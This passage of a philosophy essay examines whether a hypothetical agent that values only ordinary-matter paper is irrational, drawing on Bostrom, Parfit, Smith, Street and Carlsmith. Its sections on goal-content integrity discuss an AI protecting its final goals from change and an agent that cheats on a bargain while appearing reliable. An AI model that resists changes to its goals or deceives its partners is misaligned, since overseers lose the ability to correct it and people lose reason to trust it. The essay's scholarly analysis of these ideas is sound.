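Nick Bostrom, who introduced the paperclip maximiser, turned the Humean picture into a claim about which minds are possible. His orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a very intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, since a simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

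Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak version, for any achievable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong version, the agent needn't be twisted or handicapped in any way, and pursuing the goal is only as hard as the goal itself makes it. He tests this by imagining aliens who pay us a fortune for each paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips without payment should have no special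 trouble either. A goal such as having a number of apples on a table that is both even *and* odd fails the test, because nobody could achieve it even if they were paid to.

The same test works for the boundary. If the aliens paid us only to fasten ordinary paper, we would do that and ignore the rest, and we wouldn't need to believe anything false about antimatter or avoid thinking about it. So an agent with U = *m* can be as intelligent as one that counts both kinds.

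The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether the agent is making a mistake. Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers take rationality to require more than skill at achieving goals. Yudkowsky says the thesis describes which designs are possible, not which goals are justified. His paperclip maximiser considers only factual questions, such as how many clips will exist if it takes a certain action. It never evaluates whether paperclips are worth making, so its behaviour is no evidence that they are or aren't. The thesis does rule out the view that anyone who knows what is right must be motivated by it, since the maximiser could know what is right and still make paperclips.

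Critics who believe in objective moral truth have a serious argument against the thesis. An agent clever enough to take over the world would have to master calculus and logic, and it would discover those truths through general reasoning rather than having each one built in. Moral truths, if there are any, seem discoverable in the same way, so it is unclear why its reasoning would stop short of them. That we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant biologist who never accepts evolution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point in 2023. In the usual story, the machine understands human moral philosophy better than any human does but never applies it to its own orders. Aaronson grants that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

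The argument is better at showing that a clever agent would *learn* moral truths than that it would act on them. A biologist who rejects evolution will keep making mistakes about fossils and genes, and someone with false beliefs about arithmetic will eventually run into a contradiction. A general reasoner can notice and correct such errors. But an agent with U = *m* can predict everything as well as its rivals do and never contradict itself, so general reasoning gives it no error to correct. It could even conclude that pleasure is objectively worth promoting without changing its goal. To show that its goal would change, the critics need the further claim that such knowledge motivates every rational agent, which Hume and Williams deny. The argument is stronger as a forecast that intelligence and certain goals might often arrive together if developers train machines on human examples and don't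 write in their goals directly, even if other combinations are possible.

### Tuesdays and miles

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tried to find preferences that are irrational even though they involve no false beliefs. His best-known example, which Bostrom also quotes, is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that "Tuesday" is only a calendar convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anybody would.

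Parfit argues that this man is plainly irrational, even though he could have true beliefs and consistent preferences, so rationality must require more than these. Bostrom doesn't judge whether Parfit is right, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist draws a similar line in space. He cares a great deal about the suffering of anyone less than a mile away and not at all about the suffering of people farther off. In both cases, Parfit objects that concern drops at an arbitrary point because of a "purely positional" property, even though the suffering is no different beyond that point. Parfit doesn't object to every kind of partiality on these grounds, and caring more about one's own community needn't be arbitrary in this way.

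The antimatter agent is less like these cases than it seems. It does resemble them in one respect, because a fastened antimatter sheet is as flat and neat as an ordinary one.

| What the agent ignores | What the line depends on | Can the same thing cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| pain on future Tuesdays | the date | yes, when Tuesday arrives |
| suffering over a mile away | distance from the altruist | yes, when either person moves |
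| fastened antimatter paper | what the sheet consists of | no |

The last column matters because a movable line can lead an agent to reverse its own choices. Suppose that on Sunday Parfit's man has an appointment for a mild operation on Wednesday. He pays £10 to swap it for an agonising one on Tuesday, because he doesn't yet care about pain that day. On Tuesday, just before the operation, he cares very much and pays another £10 to swap back. He ends up with his original appointment and £20 less, all of which he could have predicted on Sunday. Anyone who finds him irrational may be reacting to this conflict between his earlier and later preferences, rather than to his singling out Tuesdays.

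The altruist has a similar problem. If he helps a man with a broken leg and an ambulance then carries the man past the one-mile boundary, the pain he was trying to relieve stops mattering to him. But ordinary sheets never become antimatter sheets, so the agent with U = *m* will never regret its earlier choices for this kind of reason.

The agent's line also depends on more than position. The antimatter paper in the thought experiment is far away, but the agent ignores it because of what it's made of, and would ignore it just as much in the next room. Parfit's diagnosis therefore doesn't directly apply, and anyone who wants to use it has to argue that a real physical difference can be as arbitrary as a date.

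### Is the pattern even inconsistent?

People often call a pattern like this inconsistent. In a pair of essays about why people who deny objective moral truth should bother with ethics, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes real inconsistency from failing to treat apparently similar cases alike. Someone who resolves both to buy a suit and not to buy it has no policy at all, whether or not they care about consistency, while treating two similar cases differently is still a policy, even if a strange one.

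U = *m* is a policy. If we write each outcome as (*m*, *a*), with the number of ordinary sheets first, the agent is indifferent between (10, 0) and (10, 1,000,000), and prefers either of them to (9, 1,000,000). Because it ranks outcomes by a single number, its preferences can't run in a circle. It will pay for a trade only if the trade raises *m* by enough to be worth the price, so no series of such trades can leave it where it started but with less money. That kind of loss is the standard penalty for incoherent preferences.

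Carlsmith doubts that the threat of such losses is a strong reason to avoid circular preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money by repeatedly trading one for another, but stopping at any point means acting against one of its preferences, and it might care about that preference more than the money. Circular preferences are also unlikely to do anyone much harm in daily life, so a person could ignore them and spend the time on something more useful, such as learning to speak in public.

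The agent could still fall into real inconsistency by saying too much. Carlsmith uses a familiar puzzle about three claims: that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and that no morally significant difference separates the cases. Most people find each claim plausible, but they can't all be true. A paper version would go like this:

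- Leaving ordinary paper loose matters.
- Leaving antimatter paper loose doesn't matter.
- Nothing that matters distinguishes the two kinds of paper.

An agent that accepts all of these claims contradicts itself. But U = *m* commits it only to the first two, so it can consistently reject the last. To fault the agent, critics have to show that it is wrong to reject that claim when it can't say why the difference matters.

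### Smith's demand for a system

Michael Smith offered one way to do this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups him with philosophers who require full information, which won't help here because the agent already knows everything relevant about antimatter. But Smith also requires the agent to deliberate correctly, which he thinks includes searching for a systematic justification of one's desires.

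Smith borrows the model from Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. A person with many separate desires looks for a more general one that would explain and support them. If adding it makes the whole set more unified, they have a rational ground for doing so, just as scientists have a ground for accepting a theory that unifies their observations. They may also have to give up desires that don't fit. Smith can therefore criticise Parfit's man without appealing to anything outside the man's own motives. The man wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday. A general wish to avoid future pain would support his desires about the other six days, but nothing else in his outlook supports the exception for Tuesdays.

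The same approach seems to work for the agent. It wants this sheet fastened and that one too, and the simplest general desire that covers these cases appears to be for *paper* to be fastened, with no mention of antimatter.

But which rule is simplest depends on the words available. An agent might think in terms of "mpaper", meaning paper made of ordinary matter. Its rule would then be "fasten mpaper", and to include antimatter paper it would have to add "and whatever is like mpaper with the charges swapped". Smith could answer that some classes are more natural than others and that a good system uses the natural ones. This would help his case about Tuesdays, which exist only by convention, but weaken his case about antimatter. The difference between particles and antiparticles is about as natural as differences get, while "paper" covers wood pulp, cotton rag and mulberry bark and has no sharp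 boundary with card, so by this standard the agent has more reason to question its category of paper than its exclusion of antimatter.

The comparison with science also has a weak point. Scientists trust simple theories partly because they tend to predict better. Carlsmith asks why anyone who thinks there is no moral truth should apply this standard to values, where there is nothing to predict. Even people who believe in moral truth may doubt that it forms a system. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* points to value pluralists, who argue that truths about what is valuable needn't form a cohesive whole. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, which would give the search for unity a goal. Nobody has shown that they would, and it is especially doubtful for an agent that starts out valuing only paper.

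### Street's coherent eccentrics

In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street argues that an agent whose attitudes are odd but fully coherent makes no mistake. She calls such an agent an ideally coherent eccentric. In her view, what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from its own evaluative attitudes together with the facts. Her examples include Parfit's man, Rawls's grass-counter, and a perfectly consistent Caligula who aims to make other people suffer.

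Street thinks that these examples mislead because philosophers describe them in only a sentence or two. Readers then imagine an ordinary human being, who would be frightened on Monday night of what Tuesday would bring. Such a person probably would be confused if he had Future-Tuesday Indifference. Street asks us to work out in detail what the eccentric would have to be like for his attitudes to be coherent. The better we do this, the stranger he becomes, and the less obvious it is that he has overlooked something. We can still be horrified by Caligula and lock him up, but we can't tell him that he has made an error by his own standards, and Street thinks there are no other standards he could have failed to meet.

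Parfit would object that this leaves out what matters most about agony. For him, the fact that something will be agony counts against choosing it, whatever the chooser's attitudes. Many people share this intuition, and it is difficult to argue them out of it.

The paper agent is a much easier eccentric for Street to defend. Nobody suffers on either side of its line, it has no later self who will object, and its goal, "maximise *m*", is coherent without a long story. Some readers will still find it a little silly, but that may be a judgment from *our* standpoint, since loose sheets seem much alike to us and we don't care much about any of them.

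### Carlsmith on drawing the curve

Carlsmith sympathizes with both sides. He writes for people who, like Street, don't believe in values independent of what anyone cares about. They may wonder why they shouldn't just follow their intuition in each case. Statisticians draw a smooth curve through scattered points because the curve is supposed to reveal something about the world, but these readers may see no reason to draw one through their intuitions if there is nothing for it to reveal.

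One answer is that some people just like their values to be consistent and tidy. He finds this too weak, because a taste for tidiness would be one preference among many, and it's not clear why it should prevail when it conflicts with, say, relieving suffering. (An agent devoted to fastening paper may be an exception here.)

Carlsmith's own answer is that people who systematise can see what they are doing with their lives, and then decide whether to go on doing it. He imagines someone who, while eating pork, is horrified to hear of a dog whose owner keeps it in a cramped crate and plans to kill it. The pig lived in much the same way, but thinking about it doesn't move them. They look for the pattern in their reactions and find that they sympathise with the animals their culture happens to favour, for reasons to do with farming, zoos and cuteness. If they had grown up somewhere that treated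 dogs as their own country treats pigs, they would have gone along with that too.

Carlsmith is more careful than a believer in moral truth, who might say that this exposes a bias. Everything a person cares about has some origin, and knowing where a concern came from doesn't show that the person should give it up. The person now sees more clearly what policy they have been following. They can also "look again" at the pig, with real attention to what is happening to it, and they may start to care. If they still feel nothing for it, they can put down the pork anyway because of what the pig went through. Carlsmith thinks it would then be right to say that they care about pigs, since people's choices partly determine what they value.

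The agent could examine itself in the same way. It came to care about ordinary paper because it learned about paper where everything is made of ordinary matter. If someone had built it out of antimatter, in an antimatter office, it would have ended up with U = *a* and ignored the sheets it now works to fasten. The agent may find its boundary a little embarrassing when it discovers this, but a parent's love for a particular child has an equally accidental history, and few parents who notice this think they should love all similar children equally.

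Looking again may not help the agent much, either. The person who attends to the pig finds suffering, which is what upset them about the dog. If the agent had liked ordinary bundles for their neat edges, it would find neat edges in a stack of antimatter sheets too, and would have to explain to itself why it didn't care about this stack. It might then change its policy, or discover that it had liked the bundles partly because they were ordinary matter. If it had never liked anything *about* ordinary bundles and simply ranked outcomes by *m*, it would find only that *a* doesn't appear in its ranking.

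This affects how strong the charge of arbitrariness can be. A boundary is arbitrary when it has nothing to do with whatever makes the things inside it worth caring about. An exception for Tuesdays looks arbitrary because pain is bad because of how it feels, and it feels the same on a Tuesday. An agent that values fastened paper for no further reason can't be accused of drawing a boundary that ignores its reasons. But it then concedes Quinn's complaint, because its whole goal looks like the urge to turn on radios. An agent that does have a reason to value fastened paper can answer Quinn, but it then has to explain why the same reason doesn't apply to paper made of antimatter.

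## Does an agent have reason to take on a new final goal?

An agent that values only ordinary paper might admit that it is odd to exclude antimatter paper, and wonder whether to start valuing it too. Perhaps it could do so by rewriting its own utility function or, like a person, by cultivating a taste. But it has to decide using its current values, which give antimatter paper no weight.

### The argument for keeping your goals

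Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to get what it now wants if it keeps wanting it, so almost any final goal gives the agent a reason to protect that goal from change. He calls this "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, and an agent should still change its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom credits two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro with the wider idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. Omohundro wrote that any advanced AI system would have certain "basic drives" unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

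Suppose the agent has 100 units of energy, and fastening a bundle of either kind takes one unit. With U = *m*, it fastens 100 ordinary bundles. It then considers switching to V = √*m* + √*a*, in which both kinds count equally but each additional bundle of a kind adds less than the last. With V, it would do best to fasten 50 of each.

| | 100 ordinary bundles | 50 bundles of each kind |
|---|---|---|
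| Score by U = *m* | 100 | 50 |
| Score by V = √*m* + √*a* | 10 | 14.1 |

The switch would leave the agent 50 bundles worse off by its present values. If it had started with V, it would have refused to change to U, because that would have lowered its score from 14.1 to 10.

The pattern is general. Let *x* be the outcome the agent would bring about with U, and *y* the outcome it would bring about with V. Since *x* is the best available outcome by U and *y* is the best by V,

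U(*x*) ≥ U(*y*) and V(*y*) ≥ V(*x*).

So an agent can't expect to do better by its present standards if it starts acting on different ones. This derivation doesn't depend on what U and V are about, and it would favour V if the agent had started with V, so it can't show that U is the better function to have.

The agent wants fastened paper, not a high score, so the fact that V would leave it more satisfied gives it no reason to switch to V. If it wanted a high score by whatever function it had, it could adopt one that gives every outcome a million points and then do nothing.

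### When changing goals makes sense

The inequality allows for ties, so an agent might take on a new goal without doing any worse by its old one. For example, it could put ordinary paper first and let antimatter paper decide only between options that are equally good for ordinary paper. It would then press the button that fastens a million antimatter sheets without affecting ordinary paper, and the extra goal would never make it lose an ordinary bundle. But this shows only that U gives the agent no reason to refuse the goal, not that U gives it a reason to accept.

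Even a tiny disadvantage would then count against the change. Bostrom points out that storing and processing part of a utility function takes resources, so an agent may have reason to delete a part that will probably never affect its choices. An agent that rarely meets exact ties could use the same reasoning to leave the tie-breaker out.

The inequality also assumes that the agent has the same options whatever its goals are. This fails when others can see its goals and respond to them. A donor who cares about antimatter paper might offer the agent 20 extra units of energy if it spends 10 units on antimatter bundles. The agent would then have 120 units and fasten 110 ordinary bundles, which is better according to U than the 100 it would fasten without the deal.

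This donor is buying bundles, but another might insist that the agent start to *value* antimatter paper. Switching to V would leave the agent worse off by U, even with 120 units, because it would fasten only 60 ordinary bundles. A weaker version of V, √*m* + *w*√*a*, might be acceptable. With *w* = 0.3, the agent would fasten about 110 ordinary bundles and 10 antimatter ones, much as under the first donor's terms. It would come out ahead by U for any *w* below about 0.45.

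But the new value would outlast the payment. Suppose the agent gets 100 units every year and the donor pays only once. With *w* = 0.3, the agent keeps spending about a twelfth of its energy on antimatter paper. It is still slightly ahead after two years, but after three years it has about 294 ordinary bundles instead of 300. An agent that foresaw this would ask for more than 20 units, or offer to sell only the bundles.

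Finally, an agent may care what its own goals are. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. Similarly, an agent that wanted to treat similar things alike would have a reason to start caring about antimatter paper, even if this meant fastening less of its own paper. An agent with U = *m* has neither wish.

### Working for a goal you don't share

Under the first donor's terms, antimatter paper has value for the agent only as a way to get energy. The agent fastens ten bundles and no more, and it would stop at five if the donor accepted five. Two agents could trade on such terms for centuries without either coming to care about what the other wants.

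This makes paying in advance risky for the donor. Once the agent has its 120 units and expects no further dealings, it does best by U if it ignores its promise and fastens 120 ordinary bundles. The agent has a reason to keep the bargain only if the donor's payment depends on whether it will do so. So a donor who has to pay first needs to tell a reliable agent from a cheat, and a clever cheat will try to look reliable.

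Bostrom describes how the agent could adopt a new final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and let others verify the change. This may be well worth doing by the agent's old values, because it allows deals that the agent would otherwise miss. The agent would then keep its word even when cheating would get it more ordinary paper. But the new goal covers only promises, so the agent would still ignore any antimatter sheet it hadn't promised to fasten.

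In a footnote, Bostrom considers a stranger case without payment. Some agents follow evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent takes it. Suppose a distant agent with U = *a* reasons just as ours does. Because of where their machines are, each needs two units of energy to fasten a bundle of its own kind and one unit to fasten a bundle of the other's kind. With 100 units each, they can fasten 50 bundles of each kind if both work on their own, or 100 of each if both work on the other's. Neither can influence the other, but by choosing to help, our agent gets evidence that its counterpart is choosing to help too.

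Bostrom says such an agent might adopt an altruistic final goal towards agents like itself, but that it could get an equivalent result by acting each time *as if* it had that goal. Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of evidence is a good reason to act. Even if it is, the agent can fasten all the antimatter paper it has reason to fasten without valuing any of it for its own sake.

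### Final goals that are useful to have

People sometimes want new final goals even when nobody is paying them to adopt them. Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, first published in 1992, starts from the usual contrast between means and ends, but his title suggests that final ends can themselves be useful to have. According to Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, a set of study notes on boredom, he thinks final ends give our activities direction, make what we do seem important and keep us mentally lively, and that somebody without any would be indifferent and bored.

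It is the *having* of the goal that is useful here, so the object of the goal can be as useless as you like. Antimatter paper might do nothing for anyone and still be worth caring about, because caring about it would give an idle person something to do. (The notes add that pursuing an end can itself become boring when the work is too routine, which doesn't bode well for fastening paper.)

MacIver (2025) suggests a related reason in a blog post he describes as half completed. Sometimes we have means we would like to use, and we look for an end that would give us a reason to use them. An agent with an idle antimatter machine might be in this position.

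Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argues that a goal you take up to avoid boredom need not be just a means of avoiding it. Someone might run two miles for the sake of running, to become healthier, or because they want some exercise and running *is* exercise. He adds the maieutic end (from the Greek for midwifery) to these familiar kinds of end. You achieve a maieutic end by coming to have other ends.

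His example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, and in time she pursues surgery for its own sake. Her wish to settle on a career explains why she chose this goal, but it needn't be why she pursues it. If she had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But she fulfils her wish to settle on a career as soon as she settles on surgery, and she remains committed to surgery afterwards.

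A critic could say that Kate still values having a career, so that is her real aim when she operates. Schmidtz replies that we can value something without pursuing it. He values his car while it sits safely parked, but he has to pursue it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Similarly, Kate can value having a career without aiming at it in her work. He accepts that some people pursue their careers only for money or to keep busy. He thinks we can't settle by definition whether the reason for choosing a goal remains the reason for pursuing it, because that is a question about human psychology.

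Schmidtz also doesn't think that people can simply decide to value something. Someone who wants a person to love can't start loving at will, but comes to love a particular person by spending time with them. Bostrom gives a similar example of people who don't especially like children but decide to have a child because they predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake. They might want to become people who care about someone in this way, or they might want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in their goals as part of it.

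### How to tell whether an adopted goal is final

Schmidtz says he may have developed his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job. He then asks whether he would have to stop wanting to write once he retires. This suggests that we can test a goal by asking whether the agent would still want it if the original reason for adopting it were gone.

Suppose an agent that hates being idle runs out of loose ordinary paper and starts fastening antimatter paper to pass the time. Then a ship brings more ordinary paper. If the agent goes back to ordinary paper, that doesn't tell us much, because it may care about both kinds but care about ordinary paper more. The free button is a better test, because pressing it doesn't take the agent away from its other work. If the agent stops pressing it once it is busy again, it was fastening antimatter paper only to pass the time.

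Another test is for somebody else to offer to fasten all the antimatter paper. An agent that wanted an occupation would be annoyed to lose it, whereas an agent that wanted the paper fastened would be delighted. These tests concern what the agent wants and does, not whether antimatter paper deserves to be anyone's final goal. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, similarly argues that the two kinds of valuing differ in a feature of desire and will. He wants an account that doesn't rule out in advance any serious view about what is valuable for its own sake.

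So Schmidtz seems to be right that an agent can choose a goal for the benefits of having it and then hold it as a final goal. But this doesn't give an agent with U = *m* a reason to take on a new one, because that agent can't be bored and doesn't want something to live for. It also wouldn't run out of things to do. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, once it has made them, keeps checking that it has 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it will never stop.

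Boredom can give a person a reason to take up some new goal, but it doesn't favor antimatter paper over stamp collecting. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's view that people can't work out what their final ends should be unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz agrees that we need a fairly stable starting point, but thinks we can leave it behind, like a launching pad. We might begin with only an instinct to survive and look for things to live for, partly because having them strengthens our will to survive. Survival then becomes a means to those new ends. Schmidtz thinks this circle is harmless and gives every end a justification.

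Even if he is right, the circle supports having things to live for, but not any particular one. Someone who chooses antimatter paper over stamps needs a reason to prefer it, such as a fondness for neat edges, and they probably had that fondness before the boredom.

### Refining values and adding them

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. This may seem to give every agent a reason to change its values. The theorem is modelled on I. J. Good's well-known 1967 result that, under certain conditions, a rational agent can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision.

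Refining means taking an option that the agent has considered only roughly and splitting it into more specific ones. Suppose an act A turns out to include two more specific acts, with values *u*₁ and *u*₂. Let *q* be the probability that doing A would have meant doing the one worth *u*₁. The agent doesn't yet know these numbers, but it has expectations about them. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

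- The agent's current value for A equals the value it expects A to have after refinement: U₀(A) = E[*q*·*u*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*u*₂].
- The agent thinks that *u*₁ and *u*₂ might differ.

The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and it is above it if the numbers differ and both have some weight. An agent that has split A can pick the better of the specific acts, so it expects to do better than U₀(A). This requires that the agent can choose between those acts and that refining uses no resources.

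Suppose an agent is considering the option "fasten 100 sheets" and hasn't thought about which sheets. As things stand, it would be equally likely to fasten ordinary or antimatter ones. An ordinary sheet is worth 1 to it, and it thinks an antimatter sheet is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3.

| What the agent does before acting | Best expected value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 |
| Distinguishes the two kinds of sheet | 150 |
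| Also works out what an antimatter sheet is worth to it | 200 |

An agent that only distinguishes antimatter paper from ordinary paper should choose antimatter, which has an expected value of 150 against 100 for ordinary paper. If the agent also works out its values, it can choose ordinary paper when antimatter sheets are worth nothing, and get 100, or antimatter when they are worth 3 each, and get 300. Its average is then 200.

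London and Mohseni allow for the time or effort that thinking usually takes. If each further refinement is worth less than the last, the agent should continue until the next one would be worth less than the time or effort it takes. For example, if successive refinements have expected gains of 40, 20 and 10, and the effort for each is equivalent to a loss of 15, the agent should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 30.

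This is a good argument for an agent that is unsure what its value covers, but it doesn't apply to one that knows it has U = *m* and is thinking of adding an unrelated goal. When the unsure agent works out what an antimatter sheet is worth, it takes the answer to be what its values implied all along, so its current estimate should match the answer it expects. The agent with U = *m* already knows that 50 bundles of each kind are worth 50 to it. If it switched to V, its new score of 14.1 wouldn't be a better estimate of the same thing. London and Mohseni say they are modelling more precise versions of commitments an agent already endorses, not experiences that transform its preferences.

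Their model does allow for entirely new options. An agent can include a catch-all act, "something I haven't thought of", and treat each new idea as a refinement of it. That could cover the discovery that a radio signal can fasten distant paper. But discovering a new option doesn't give the agent a new goal, and this option has no value under U.

### Gaining from refinement when goals conflict

London and Mohseni also apply refinement to conflicts. Suppose one of an agent's values favours option A and another favours the alternative. A closer look at A may reveal a version of it that is best by both values, so the agent doesn't have to weigh one against the other. They prove that this happens with positive probability, but they assume that the agent already gives some probability to a range of cases in which such a version exists. The conclusion therefore adds little to the assumption. Looking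 for such a version before weighing the values is still sensible.

Their main example of a conflict between agents is an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first, whatever one gets, the other loses. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about. Neither comes to want what the other wants, and both gain because their goals differ, just as the agent and its donor did.

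The general results are less secure than the orange example. For games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, London and Mohseni conclude that refinement raises the players' expected total payoff at the best equilibrium. Their theorem requires only that the changes in the two players' payoffs aren't perfectly opposed, but their proof assumes that the changes don't tend to be opposed at all. For bargaining, they use John Nash's solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Their proof relies on the claim that neither party loses when more deals become possible, which isn't true in general. In a standard counterexample, additional deals move the solution from gains of 0.75 each to gains of 1 and 0.7. So new possible deals can leave an agent worse off, although both sides gain in symmetrical cases like the orange.

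### Giving weight to what others want

An agent might also care about antimatter paper because somebody else does. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, where "Clippy" stands for any paperclip maximiser, Carlsmith argues that people should give some weight to the preferences of agents whose values differ from theirs. He discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer that belongs to very slow aliens. Fridman wants their society to be quite different, but he wouldn't slaughter them all to escape. Carlsmith thinks a nice person spares the aliens partly because they don't want to die, and that this preference matters in itself, whatever else the aliens value.

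Valuing *a* is different from adopting another agent's goals. Let *s* measure how far some distant agent gets what it wants, and compare an agent that has U = *m* + *k*·*a* with one that has U = *m* + *j*·*s*, where *j* and *k* are positive. If the distant agent wants its antimatter paper fastened, both will press the free button. If it changes its mind and wants the sheets loose, the agent that values *s* will help unclip them, while the agent that values *a* will want them to stay fastened. If nobody cares about the antimatter paper, as in the original thought experiment, the agent that values *s* has no reason to press the button.

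Carlsmith doesn't think we should give everyone's preferences full weight. Preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible whatever they are for, can appeal to people who don't want to impose their own arbitrary tastes on the world. He thinks it fails when applied to merely possible people, paperclip maximisers and especially sadists. He has in mind giving help that requires little sacrifice, showing respect, and not killing, robbing or enslaving anyone. He is also more accommodating towards merely meaningless goals than towards cruel ones.

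To show where the limits might lie, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main interest is making paperclips, which they store in boxes in their garages. A liberal society should leave these people alone, as it does stamp collectors. He then supposes that they become the most powerful group by fair means and will turn most of the resources in reach into paperclips, though everyone else keeps a generous share. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong as killing people and taking their property. He adds that respecting other people's goals doesn't guarantee a good future, because love, joy and beauty will last only if agents who care about them have enough power to sustain them.

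None of this gives an agent with U = *m* a reason to be nice. Carlsmith is writing for people, and he appeals to an ethic of tolerance that many of them already accept. He also mentions practical benefits, since tolerant societies attract talented people and waste less on conflict, but the agent would care about these only as far as they led to more ordinary bundles. Caring about *s* would be another new final goal, which the agent would judge by U like any other. But a person who already gives some weight to what others want could have a reason to help without adopting the goal. If they learned that somebody far away wanted a million antimatter sheets fastened, and they could do it by pressing a button and lose nothing, they would have a reason to press it even if they didn't care about the sheets themselves.

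## Must everything valued for its own sake be a form of one good?

Someone who presses the button because a stranger wants the sheets fastened seems to care about at least two things, their own projects and what the stranger wants. Value monists think any such list is superficial, because there is only one basic good and everything else worth having is a form or a cause of it. Value pluralists think there are several basic goods, none of which reduces to the others.

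Plato's *Philebus* begins with a quarrel between two monists. Philebus says that pleasure is the good for every living creature, while Socrates says that the good is thought, intelligence and memory. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood 2015) explains that both sides in such a quarrel can agree that many different things, such as money and umbrellas, are worth having because they are useful. The dispute is about what is good for its own sake at the most basic level. A happy life may be good for its own sake too, but perhaps only because of the pleasures in it.

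Heathwood counts goods by asking what *makes* each thing good, a question he takes from the philosopher William Frankena. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, says that drinking coffee and finishing a logic proof are good because they are pleasant. The two pleasures differ, but the difference is not part of the explanation, so the hedonist believes in only one good. A pluralist who values pleasure and knowledge gives a separate explanation for each, and so believes in two goods, even if she claims to value just one thing, "being either pleasure or knowledge".

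Whether there is one good or many is a separate question from whether goods can be measured. A hedonist could agree with Franz Brentano that it is foolish to say the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied 127 times, would equal that of a Beethoven symphony. A pluralist who thinks pleasure and knowledge are separate goods could still know exactly how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

### Does choosing require something in common?

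In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates discusses people who say they knew what was best but were overcome by pleasure. He supposes, perhaps only for the sake of argument, that the good is the same as the pleasant. Their excuse then becomes the absurd claim that they chose less pleasure because pleasure overcame them. Socrates thinks they misjudged the amounts, since nearby pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do. He says we would be saved by an art of measurement that weighs all pleasures and pains, near and far. It would work because the things being weighed differ only in amount.

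In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argues that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, and that everyone desires happiness. To show that people desire nothing else, he has to explain why they plainly want virtue, fame and money for their own sake. He answers that these things begin as means to happiness and become parts of it. A miser first wants money for what it buys and later just wants to have it, because having it has become part of his idea of happiness. In *A System of Logic*, Mill argues for a single standard on the grounds that if there were several ultimate principles, the same action could be right under one and wrong under another, and we would then need a more general principle to decide between them.

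Mill's claim that happiness has parts creates a problem for monism. If music, health, virtue and money are parts of happiness and have nothing else in common, "happiness" may just name a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) raises this worry about "well-being", a singular noun that may stand for a group of things. A theory on which only well-being matters could then in fact be pluralist.

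The survey *Value Theory* (2014) lists Henry Sidgwick among the classical hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he acknowledged that people seem to value knowledge, beauty and freedom apart from any pleasure they bring. But anyone who treats these as separate ends has to decide when to pursue knowledge rather than beauty, and how much pain either is worth. Sidgwick found no systematic way to decide except by comparing how much happiness each produces.

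All three arguments suggest that we can't choose rationally between two goods unless they share something. Bernard Williams called this kind of assumption "utterly baseless". He points out that people weigh how a thing looks against what it costs without treating beauty as a kind of saving, or both as examples of some third thing. Even if we need a single good to act as Mill's umpire, that need is no evidence that there is one.

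### Two universes and a loss of liberty

W. D. Ross tries to show directly that there are several goods. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he asks us to compare two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is thoroughly virtuous and one where everyone is vicious. If the virtuous universe is better, pleasure can't be the only good. To show that pleasure is also a good, Ross then compares two equally virtuous universes, one full of pleasure and the other full of pain. His full list of goods, as Heathwood summarises it, also includes knowledge and the matching of pleasure and pain to what people deserve.

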